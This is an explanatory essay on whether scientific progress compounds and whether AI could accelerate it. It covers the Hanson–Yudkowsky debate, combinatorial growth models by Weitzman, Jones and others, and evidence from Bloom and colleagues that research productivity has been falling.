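# Whether scientific discoveries compound, and whether AI makes them compound faster

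## What it means for scientific progress to compound

Scientific progress compounds when discoveries make later discoveries easier, so that existing knowledge helps people gain new knowledge faster. The comparison is with compound interest, where interest itself earns interest. Economists, historians of science and AI researchers have asked whether science works like this. The question matters more now because some people expect advanced AI to bring very rapid progress (in some forecasts, a century's worth in a decade). Part of their reasoning is that each discovery would lead to many others.

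### The argument and its three claims

Researchers leave most open problems in science alone because solving them would take too much time, skill or equipment. An insight here means a piece of knowledge that reduces what is needed to solve a whole range of problems. Calculus is the usual example because it provided one general method for problems about motion and change that had each needed a separate trick.

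Researchers then work through the problems that have become easier. Most of the solutions lead to little else, but some are insights too, and make further problems easier. Occasionally a solution opens a new field, where the first problems are easy because nobody has worked on them. If such solutions are common enough, each round of discovery makes the next one easier, and the same research effort (the total amount of work that people or AI systems put into research) yields more and more.

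This argument runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- Insights unlock other discoveries.
- The process sustains itself, meaning that each round of discoveries leads to a next round at least as large.
- AI speeds the process up.

Calculus made much of later physics possible, which supports the claim that insights lead to other discoveries. This example doesn't show whether such chains of discovery continue or eventually stop. AI could speed up science without any compounding, for example by doubling the number of experiments while each result leads to no more follow-up work than before. And a self-sustaining process might still be too slow for anyone to notice in their lifetime.

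### Cascades, cycles and insight

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, which led them to ask how one discovery brings about another.

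Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used the word cascade for a chain in which one thing leads to a different thing, which leads to another. In his historical example, farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, which led to records of debt and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky offered this as his own interpretation. In the comments, Hanson found it implausible that writing was the main cause of the faster growth that came with farming, and thought specialisation a more promising candidate. Disputes about cascades are hard to settle because, even when one invention plausibly led to another, it is very hard to establish how long the second would have taken without the first.

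Yudkowsky defines a cycle as a very regular cascade in which the same step repeats, with each round's output becoming the next round's input. He distinguishes this from insight, such as understanding addition, which covers every case at once. To illustrate the difference, he imagined creatures without this insight that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, one special case at a time. Eventually the special cases cover almost everything the creatures meet, and general addition would bring them no further advantage.

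Yudkowsky wrote that insights have often cascaded in human history but do not quite cycle. Nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful, then three times as powerful. Each discovery takes a new idea, which makes scientific progress harder to forecast because cycles are the part that people know how to calculate.

His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists call the multiplication factor of this chain reaction k, which the University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. On 2 December 1942 the team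 drew a neutron-absorbing control rod out of the pile a little at a time. At each setting before the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. The last pull, of twelve inches, raised k to 1.0006, and the count then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky proposed asking what the equivalent multiplication factor is for an AI that improves itself. In science, this factor is the average number of further discoveries that one discovery makes possible. Turing had already compared minds to atomic piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described most human minds as "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, he wrote, one idea may give rise to a whole theory.

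### Many small innovations or a few large insights

Hanson accepted that technologies lead to one another. As Scott Alexander summarises his view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad, with many people contributing over decades or centuries. But Hanson doubted that large insights account for much of the total value. In *Meta is max*, Hanson (2008) pointed to studies of particular innovations in biology, technology and business, which suggest that most of the value comes from vast numbers of small innovations. Even the computer needed scores of supporting innovations before it could fulfil its potential.

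Hanson could name only about four innovations that had visibly pushed world growth off its steady path: animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He estimated that each made innovations accumulate at least sixty times faster. He argued that the first farmers were better than their immediate ancestors at making further improvements, though not much better at getting food.

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart tried to set off a chain of improvements on purpose. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, concluded from this case that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come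 from a large community of builders and users. In a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he wrote that bursts of mutual improvement among tools do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of history have substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

Yudkowsky answered that the loop in Engelbart's laboratory had been too weak to count as a test. Cutting and pasting text makes writing easier but does little for the hard part, having the ideas, so only a small part of the gain went into inventing the next tool. The laboratory also took nearly all its technology from outside. A group that creates 1% of the progress it uses, and becomes 50% better at creating it, gains only 0.5% overall.

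Yudkowsky and Hanson came closer to a shared question when they discussed insight. Yudkowsky wrote that alchemists memorised long lists of things one could do with acid, and that the work became much easier once scientists understood chemistry. Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone relying on future insights has to ask how often they occur and how many would be needed. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more powerful, but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. Yudkowsky responded that whether such insights exist is a very different question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

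Hanson has good evidence about where economic value comes from, but weaker evidence about what made all the small innovations possible. Thousands of improvements to computers may be worth more than the first computer, but they depended on it, and adding up their value does not settle how much credit the original idea deserves. Yudkowsky's examples, calculus and farming, are famous because so much followed from them, so they are weak evidence of how much follows from a typical discovery.

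Yudkowsky's case for very fast AI progress also depends less on compounding in human science than one might expect. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he observed that people gained from agriculture, science and computers but could not use those gains to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking, through a software feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and so produce better AI systems. He found it plausible that, if human brains stayed as they are and nothing else improved the thinkers, the years from 2000 to 2100 would bring roughly as much technological change as the century before.

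### The arithmetic of the multiplication factor

Suppose that each discovery leads on average to k others, and that k stays constant. Counting the original discovery, the average total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. When k is below 1, this sum is 1/(1−k), which gives 2 discoveries at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. When k is above 1, the terms keep growing and the average total has no limit, though any single chain may still die out early by chance.

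Hanson's question about how often insights occur can now be stated in terms of k. Suppose 1 discovery in 100 is a great insight that leads directly to 36 others, while each of the remaining 99 leads directly to 0.5 on average. A hundred discoveries then lead directly to 36 + 49.5 = 85.5 more, so k is about 0.86 and the average discovery produces about 7 in all, counting itself. Because k is below 1, the process runs down even though some insights lead to dozens of discoveries.

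The great insight leads directly to 36 discoveries, each of which accounts for about 7 on average, counting itself, so roughly 250 discoveries trace back to the great insight. An ordinary discovery accounts for between 4 and 5. A historian of this imaginary science who studied only the famous cases might therefore conclude, mistakenly, that the process sustained itself. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If 2 discoveries in 100 were great insights instead of 1, k would be 1.21, and the chain would on average grow without limit.

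Science continues even when the value is below 1, because researchers keep starting new lines of work that depend little on the latest results. Fission likewise continues in a reactor with k below 1 if an outside source supplies neutrons. In a worked example from the US Department of Energy's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a steady level of 2,500 when k is 0.6 and 71,400 when k is 0.986. The level rises almost 29-fold, though the reaction never sustains itself. AI could in principle have a similar effect on science, speeding it up enormously without a runaway process.

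The time that each step takes matters as much as k. At k = 1.2, the number of discoveries per step doubles in about 3.8 steps, which is about 19 years if a step takes five years and less than two years if it takes six months. Over a decade, output per step grows by 44% with five-year steps and about 38-fold with six-month steps. Fermi's pile shows the same effect. Its reaction rate doubled only every two minutes because its growth depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Yudkowsky noted that if the undelayed neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

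If each discovery leads to fewer than one further discovery on average (k < 1), the chain eventually ends, however short the steps are. At k = 0.9, a chain averages ten discoveries, counting the first, and shortening each step from years to weeks makes them arrive sooner without adding any more.

Whether k is slightly below or slightly above 1 makes little difference over a century. A chain with k = 0.99 eventually dies out and one with k = 1.01 on average grows forever, but with five-year steps the first produces about 19 discoveries in a century and the second about 23. People living in that century could not confidently tell whether k was above or below 1.

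### Why nobody has measured it

The multiplication factor, k, is an aid to thinking, and nobody has measured it directly for science. Discoveries differ too much for a simple count to be very informative. Many also draw on several earlier discoveries, and giving each of those full credit for the new one would count it several times and make k too high.

The value of k depends on research effort, whereas for a given arrangement of uranium it is closer to fixed. A discovery may make ten problems solvable, but if researchers take up only three of them, at most three solutions follow. More people or AI systems could raise k by taking up the rest, until they began to duplicate one another's work or the easier problems ran out. An estimate of k from one period is therefore weak evidence about its value in a period with far more researchers.

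In 2008 Yudkowsky remarked that economists seldom measure how many discoveries it takes to produce a new one and, as far as he could tell, did not ask where discoveries come from. Hanson and other commenters pointed him to research on economic growth that addresses this question, including models in which new ideas arise from combinations of old ones. Yudkowsky took back the remark and went to read the research.

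## Models in which new ideas are combinations of old ones

The growth models that commenters recommended to Yudkowsky in 2008 treat invention as recombination, which means joining existing ideas, methods or tools to make a new idea. Later inventors can then combine that idea with others. For example, once the light bulb existed, people could combine it with other things to make headlights, spotlights and desk lamps.

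Economists have built mathematical models of this observation to work out when discoveries would compound. In these models, that depends mostly on how common good combinations are and how much it costs to find them.

### Counting pairs of ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built the best-known model of this kind. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. In the model, researchers pair two existing ideas and test the result, and each success becomes another idea they can pair. His example from industry was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of his light-bulb apparatus before one worked as a filament.

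The article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 different pairs. If 1% of the pairs prove useful, researchers gain 49 new ideas (rounding down) and have 149. Those make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. Continuing in the same way gives these figures:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
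| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The stock grows by roughly half in each of the first few rounds, and then much faster. Growth speeds up because the multiplication factor, k, rises, whereas in Fermi's pile it stayed nearly constant. The 49 ideas of the first round lead to 60 in the second, so k is 1.2, and it then climbs to 1.8, 2.6, 4.6, 12 and 97. A new idea can pair with everything already in the stock, so a larger stock gives each new idea more successors.

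The explosion also depends on starting with enough ideas. If researchers start with 40 ideas and 1% of pairs are useful, the stock of ideas levels off at about 55, because each round adds fewer ideas than the last until the untested pairs run out. If they start with 60, the stock reaches only 164 after eight rounds, but it passes 700 after twelve and 30,000 after fourteen. The threshold is about 50 starting ideas. So discovery can stop even in a model where every new idea is a combination of old ones.

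### The long plateau

A related model removes the possibility of stalling. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman described it in a 2019 working paper that *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* summarises. They replaced Weitzman's deliberate research with random tinkering. Any pair of existing things has some chance of producing a new one, any set of three has a smaller chance, and so on for larger sets. Economists and biologists call the resulting equation the TAP equation, after the "theory of the adjacent possible". The adjacent possible is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists.

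In its simplest form, if M is the number of things that exist now, the number at the next step is

M + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + α₄ × (number of quadruples) + …

where each α is the chance that a combination of that size works. Suppose there are 10 things at the start, and the chance is 1 in 100 for a pair, 1 in 1,000 for a triple, and ten times smaller for each further part. After eight steps there are about 20 things. After twelve there are about 104, after thirteen about 21,000, and at the fourteenth step the number has more than 800 digits.

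Under the pair-counting rule, 10 ideas would give only 45 pairs and, on average, half a useful idea. The TAP equation doesn't stall like this because it counts every combination again at each step, including those already tried. Takeoff is therefore inevitable, however small the chance that a combination works, and that chance affects only how long the plateau lasts. It's a strong assumption that old combinations keep giving new results at the same rate forever, though retrying one does sometimes work, for instance when better materials become available.

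Koppl and colleagues suggested that this dynamic made an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere, at some time, though they did not claim to explain why it came to Britain when it did. As in the model, world income per person stayed low for many centuries and then rose steeply. This is weak evidence for the model, because many other explanations of the industrial revolution fit the same curve. The equation also implies that growth should have kept accelerating, but income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for about a hundred years.

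### Simple circuits before complex ones

Counting combinations leaves out which inventions depend on which others. W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak studied these dependencies by letting inventions evolve inside a computer. Arthur explained in *An Experiment in Evolution* that a computer can't easily tell whether combining papermaking with the Haber process (a way of making ammonia) would do anything useful. So *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) used logic circuits, which turn inputs of ones and zeros into outputs and are easy to check.

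The program followed a procedure from Arthur's *Combinatorial Evolution* (2016). It started with a "soup" of elements, joined some of them together, kept any useful combinations, and put these back into the soup as building blocks. A circuit counted as useful if it met a need on a list that Arthur and Polak had written in advance.

After about 250,000 steps, the program had produced complicated circuits, including one that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Such a circuit has sixteen inputs and nine outputs, and the number of possible ways to match outputs to inputs has more than 177,000 digits. Blind search would practically never find the right one. The program found it because it had kept simpler circuits that met simpler needs. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the simpler circuits did not appear and the complex needs went unmet.

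When Arthur and Polak removed intermediate inventions from their simulation, later inventions disappeared. This is clear evidence that insights unlock others in at least one artificial world. Historians can't run the same test on real inventions, such as removing radio from the past to see how long radar would have taken.

It is less clear how far the result applies to real technology, because Arthur and Polak chose the needs that the simulation had to meet. They supplied a series of useful intermediate goals, while inventors often have no use for the half-finished parts of a future machine. *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called the simulation a standard genetic algorithm (a program that varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones) that embodied some of Arthur's own thinking, and asked what the theory could predict.

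### The cost of testing ideas

Weitzman did not think growth would explode forever. He concluded that it is ultimately limited more by people's ability to process a great many candidate ideas into usable form than by their ability to generate new ones.

Suppose, as in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, that it costs $1 million to combine two ideas and find out whether the result works. US national income was about $21 trillion in 2020, so if Americans had spent all of it on research, they could have tested 21 million pairs that year. That would cover all 1.6 million new pairs in the sixth round of the table, but only about one in seven of the 153 million in the seventh. From then on, more possible pairs make no difference, because researchers can't test all the ones they already have.

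Growth then settles at a steady exponential rate. It still compounds, because each successful technology brings in income, part of which pays for the search for further technologies. The number of untested combinations no longer affects the growth rate.

Steady growth here also requires the share of useful pairs to stay the same. If complex ideas are harder to combine than simple ones, the share falls and growth can stop. If inventors get better at picking promising pairs, the share rises, and in some versions of the model growth accelerates without limit. Weitzman described these cases but could not determine which one matches reality.

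### The best of many draws

In the pair-counting model, an idea is either useful or not. The economist Charles Jones thought quality mattered more. A light bulb is valuable because it gives better light than a candle, and someone with a bulb has little use for a candle. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), he therefore asked how the best available idea improves as people try more combinations.

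Jones compares ideas to recipes that combine ingredients. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Researchers learn a recipe's quality by evaluating it. Jones treats these qualities as independent random draws from one fixed distribution and assumes people use only the best recipe found so far. Most recipes are bad. When Paul Romer, another growth economist, presented calculations of how many combinations are possible, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream.

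Suppose researchers have made D draws, and let p be the chance that one more draw beats the current best. As D increases, the current best improves, so p shrinks. Jones's central result is that D × p stays stable, with an average of about 1. The chance of an improvement is therefore around 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 draws, and around 1 in a million after a million.

The proof starts with the chance q that a single draw exceeds a given quality. All D draws fall below that quality with probability (1 − q)^D. Setting q equal to m/D gives (1 − m/D)^D, which approaches e^(−m) as D grows. So the chance that D × p is at least m is about e^(−m), whatever distribution the qualities come from. For example, D × p exceeds 3 about 5% of the time.

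How much each new best improves on the last depends on the distribution of quality. In an exponential distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds quality z is e^(−z). Setting D × e^(−z) equal to 1, where D is the number of draws, gives z = ln D. The most likely best is therefore about 6.9 for 1,000 draws and 13.8 for 1,000,000. (The average best is about 0.6 higher in each case.) To double the quality, researchers have to square the number of draws, so doubling it again to 27.6 would take a trillion draws.

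This is a severe form of fishing out, the tendency of progress to get harder as the easier discoveries are used up. Even if a research system made a thousand times more draws each century than in the century before, quality would rise by only 6.9 units per century. Starting from 6.9, that is growth of 100% in the first century, 50% in the second and 33% in the third, so the growth rate would fall towards zero.

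Combinations can make up for this. If a recipe can include or omit each ingredient, N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the most likely quality of the best one is about 6.9. Twenty make about a million, with a best of 13.9, and forty make about a trillion, with a best of 27.7. The best recipe's quality now doubles whenever the number of ingredients doubles, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best quality eventually does too.

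In this model, the number of recipes grows very rapidly, but good recipes also become rarer very rapidly. These two effects cancel out, so the quality of the best recipe grows at a steady exponential rate.

### What has to be true for steady growth

The cancellation works only if the best recipes become rarer at the right speed. Jones worked out what happens under several distributions when people evaluate every recipe and the number of ingredients grows exponentially:

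| Distribution of quality | The best of D draws grows in line with | Growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto (very good recipes are fairly common) | a power of D | Explosive |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln D) | The growth rate itself keeps rising |
| Exponential | ln D | Steady, at the growth rate of ingredients |
| Normal | √(ln D) | Steady, at half that rate |
| Gompertz (very good recipes are extremely rare) | ln(ln D) | The same amount each period, so the growth rate falls towards zero |

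Jones did not measure the distribution directly, and both normal and lognormal are plausible. Adding many independent influences tends to give a normal distribution, and multiplying them tends to give a lognormal one. So if the contributions of an invention's parts add together, the model gives steady growth, but if they multiply, growth accelerates without limit.

Jones's indirect evidence comes from counts of patents and papers. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, which uses a Pareto distribution, each new best idea is a large improvement, so a constant number of them per year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model the typical improvement is small, so steady growth requires a number that rises each year. The US Patent Office granted American inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model implies. But in 2019 it granted 390,000 patents,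 including 186,000 to Americans, and between 1950 and 1990 patenting grew in 121 of 129 fields of technology. The number of academic papers has grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970.

These counts fit Jones's model better than Kortum's, but they only weakly support the idea that combinations drive growth. The counts would also rise if scientists divided the same work into more papers, and Jones notes that changes in patent law make the recent figures hard to interpret.

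The model also needs a steady supply of new ingredients, which come from researchers in Jones's equations. The number of ingredients they evaluate each year depends on the number of researchers, with a reduction for duplication and crowding, and on how much earlier work helps later work. This help is measured by a number φ, which Jones assumes is below 1. If there is no duplication, the number of ingredients grows in the long run at the growth rate of the research workforce divided by (1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, a workforce that grows by 1% a year makes the number of ingredients grow by 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate of ingredients falls towards zero.

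Although each insight in this model makes others possible, research effort must keep growing to sustain the pace of discovery. Jones assumes that the research workforce grows with the population. If AI systems could do the same work as researchers, and total research effort grew by 20% a year, the same formula would give growth of 40% a year. This would be extremely fast, but it would come from the growing supply of AI systems and last only as long as that supply kept growing at the same pace.

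The model's least realistic assumption seems to be that researchers can evaluate every recipe. The twenty-first ingredient adds about a million recipes, and the forty-first adds about a trillion. Jones replies that people can dismiss some recipes, such as chicken ice cream, without cooking them, and that chess grandmasters often find the best move among an astronomical number of possibilities. Only the few promising recipes need serious work, and in the simplest version of the model, their number per researcher stays constant.

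The result would change if every evaluation cost money, because the number of draws needed for steady growth rises faster than exponentially. No budget could keep up for long, so progress would slow. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* traces the difference between Weitzman and Jones to this cost. Weitzman makes testing expensive but assumes that good combinations stay equally common, while Jones lets them become rare but makes the initial sorting free.

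Jones also considered letting new ideas serve as ingredients, which is closer to what people usually mean by compounding. The number of possible recipes could then grow even faster than 2^N. He left this out of the main model because, like Weitzman, he thought the real constraint was people's capacity to evaluate ideas.

### AI that predicts which combinations will work

If discovery is limited by the capacity to sort through candidates, AI could matter a great deal, because much of its use in science is predicting which candidates are worth testing. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models this. One of its examples is Atomwise, a company that uses AI to predict which of a vast number of possible molecules might make safe and effective drugs.

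In their model, each researcher can use only part of what humanity knows, and can combine the pieces in every possible way. The number of discoveries depends on a parameter, s, for how well researchers can search these combinations. With C possible combinations, the number of discoveries is proportional to (Cˢ − 1)/s. As s approaches zero, this expression approaches the natural logarithm of C, as in Jones's model with an exponential distribution.

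A small increase in s can greatly increase the number of discoveries. When s is 0, researchers who can use 20, 40 or 80 pieces of knowledge make about 14, 28 and 55 discoveries (in arbitrary units), so doubling their knowledge doubles their output. When s is 0.1, they make 30, 150 and 2,550. Collaboration also becomes more valuable, because merging two teams that know different things exactly doubles what one of them would have discovered when s is 0, and more than doubles it when s is above 0.

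Agrawal and colleagues treat a new AI system as an increase in s. They assume that s always drifts back to zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any AI. A set of 266 ideas has about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Under this assumption, AI that predicts good combinations speeds up discovery for a time but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. The model doesn't determine how long the faster period lasts.

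If s instead settles at any value above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without bound. Whether the model predicts a temporary boost or an explosion therefore depends entirely on the assumption about where s settles. The argument from the number of atoms isn't decisive, since an AI system doesn't need to look at every combination. It could rule out millions at once by learning, for example, that a whole family of compounds is toxic. Agrawal and colleagues also had a practical reason for their assumption, since unbounded growth rates would make any reasonable growth model break down.

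AI that helps researchers find existing knowledge has a more lasting effect in the same model. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of pieces of knowledge a researcher can use is the total raised to some power below 1. If that power is 0.5, a researcher can use 100 pieces out of 10,000. If better search tools raise it to 0.6, the researcher can use about 250. This change would raise the long-run growth rate from 2% to 2.5%, assuming the population grows by 1% a year and there is no duplication. The increase would be permanent because access to knowledge, unlike s, does not drift back in the model.

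Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later acknowledged these choices in *AI in Science* (2025). They remarked in a footnote that explosive growth is trivial to produce in models of combinatorial search, and they limited themselves to changes in a steady growth rate to discipline their modelling. They would regard a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% a year as transformational.

They also divided research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a way to test it, and testing it. Overall productivity is the product of the productivities at each stage, so if AI doubles productivity in design but productivity in testing halves, overall productivity stays the same. They assumed, rather than derived from the model, that some of this work would need human judgment for roughly the next ten years.

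### How far apart the combined ideas are

The models so far treat all combinations alike, but some join neighbouring ideas and others join ideas from different fields. When the Hubble Space Telescope's first images came out blurred in 1990, scientists sharpened them with algorithms that doctors later adopted. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, asked whether AI would lead companies to attempt more or fewer combinations across fields.

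In their model, a company chooses how distant from each other the ideas it combines are. Distant combinations fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. A success also creates a bridge between fields, which gives everyone shorter routes to further combinations. The bridge is a small cascade and also a spillover, a benefit that research in one field brings to work in another.

In the March 2026 version, full automation reduced the chosen distance to zero, and the growth of knowledge stopped. This result followed directly from the three economists' formula for the power of AI in research, which multiplied the share of tasks done by AI, raised to a power κ, by the share done by people, raised to the power 1 − κ. With κ at 0.6, the product is 0.42 when AI does 30% of the tasks, 0.51 at 60%, 0.37 at 90%, and zero at 100%, however capable the AI is.

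They defended the formula by arguing that AI tends to direct researchers to fields that already have plenty of data, and that companies with similar AI tools will pursue the same ideas. Those are reasons to expect some loss of originality, but they don't show that research without people would be entirely unoriginal.

As long as AI doesn't do all the tasks, the same formula leads companies to attempt more distant combinations as AI's share of the tasks grows, up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, they attempt closer ones. Bazzichi and colleagues found that competition also affects how distant the combinations are. A risky project pays off only if the winner can profit from it for long enough, and AI helps rivals overtake the winner sooner. In their simulations, a falling price of AI drew more companies into research, which shortened monopolies. Knowledge then grew more slowly than when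 the price rose.

Bridges between distant fields add to this problem, because a company that builds one also opens new opportunities for its rivals. The interests of science can therefore conflict with the profits of the company that starts the cascade. The conflict would probably be weaker for university scientists, who usually gain when others build on their work.

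## Whether research gets harder as knowledge grows

Weitzman and Jones made different assumptions about whether good combinations become rarer as knowledge grows. Economists have studied this question using records of research spending, patents, crop yields and economic growth, and most of them interpret these records with the same equation.

### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Its usual form is

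new ideas per year = α × S^λ × A^φ

where S is research effort, A is the stock of ideas (in practice, some measure of how good technology is) and α is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the "stepping on toes" effect, the loss from duplication and crowding when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75.

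As in Jones's model, φ (phi) measures how much earlier work helps. If φ is above 0, the same researchers find more new ideas when they start with a larger stock of knowledge. If φ is below 0, they find fewer, because the easy discoveries have already been made and the added knowledge doesn't make up for that.

Economists usually want to explain percentage growth, so they divide both sides by A. The growth rate is then α × S^λ × A^(−β), where β (beta) is 1 − φ. This β measures fishing out in the sense of how much harder steady percentage growth becomes as the stock of ideas grows. Each time that stock doubles, the growth rate from a fixed research effort falls by a factor of 2^β.

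Suppose that research effort never changes, and that the stock of ideas starts at 1 and grows by 2% in the first year. After a century, the results are:

| φ | β | Stock of ideas | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.4% a year |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.7% a year |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1% a year |
| 1 | 0 | 7.4 | 2% a year |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Infinite | Infinite |

When φ is 0.5, old ideas help, since the same number of researchers add twice as much each year at the end of the century as at the start. But the stock has quadrupled, so percentage growth has halved. For insights to unlock other discoveries, φ only has to be above 0. For a fixed number of researchers to keep up exponential growth, φ has to be at least 1, the value Paul Romer assumed in his 1990 growth model. If φ is above 1, the stock becomes infinite in a finite time, so the equation must stop applying before then.

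### When better technology supplies more researchers

AI could make research effort, S, depend on the level of technology, A. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI systems. S is then proportional to A, so the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ−β).

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, because every advance raises the growth rate. If λ equals β, growth is steady. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows even though research effort keeps increasing.

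For example, suppose λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of A takes ten years. If β is 0.5, the next two doublings take 8.4 and 7.1 years, and under the equation A doubles infinitely many times within about 63 years. If β is 1, the next two take 11.9 and 14.1 years, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before.

The same condition can be stated more simply. In the long run, each doubling of research effort leads to λ/β doublings of A. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), rapid progress sustains itself only if doubling inputs at least doubles outputs, and continues to do so through many doublings. The paper cites estimates for several kinds of software in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency, which would put λ above β for software. These estimates don't show whether the same is true of other technologies, and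 a better seed or drug doesn't supply more researchers in any case.

### More researchers for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether constant research effort has produced constant growth. In each case, they divided a growth rate, such as the yearly improvement in computer chips, by the research effort behind it. This gives research productivity, which would stay constant if β were 0.

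Bloom and colleagues measured effort as research spending divided by the average pay of university graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. In the 2017 version of the paper, they explained that they divided by pay because technology makes a country richer, which raises both its research spending and its researchers' pay. A fixed share of national income therefore always hires about the same share of the workforce. This is why economic growth has not enlarged the research workforce in the way that better software could multiply AI researchers.

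The clearest result is for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35% a year. Over the same period, the research effort of about forty chip makers and equipment suppliers rose 18-fold, or between 8-fold and 26-fold under other ways of adding up their spending. If research productivity had stayed level, an 18-fold rise in effort would have had chips improving 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

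Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in agriculture, medicine and the US economy as a whole:

| What improved | Period | Increase in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
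| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The crop figures cover only research on seeds. When the four economists added research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity fell by less, and for cotton it rose.

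For the two diseases, they compared the years of life saved with the number of publications about clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per cancer trial publication fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. But it had risen until the mid-1980s, so research in a field may get easier before it gets harder. The result also depends heavily on which publications are counted. When they used all cancer publications instead of only those about trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2.

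The last row uses total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after economists subtract the effect of more workers and more capital. Research productivity for the whole economy halved about every 13 years, so the United States would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. That is an increase of about 5.5% a year, or roughly eightfold over 40 years. Actual effort rose by 4.3% a year, and growth in total factor productivity fell by a little under half.

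### Chips and the whole economy compared

Research productivity has fallen quickly for chips, but relative to the growth of the technology, it has fallen much less than in the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, this is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, their published estimate is 3.1, and their online appendix (2019) gives 2.5 or 2.6 using other measures of pay.

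A β of 0.2 means a φ of 0.8, so existing knowledge helped chip designers a great deal. The number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year grew by about 28% annually. Research productivity still fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers to sustain a very high percentage growth rate. In the whole economy, φ is about −2, and each researcher added less every year even in absolute terms.

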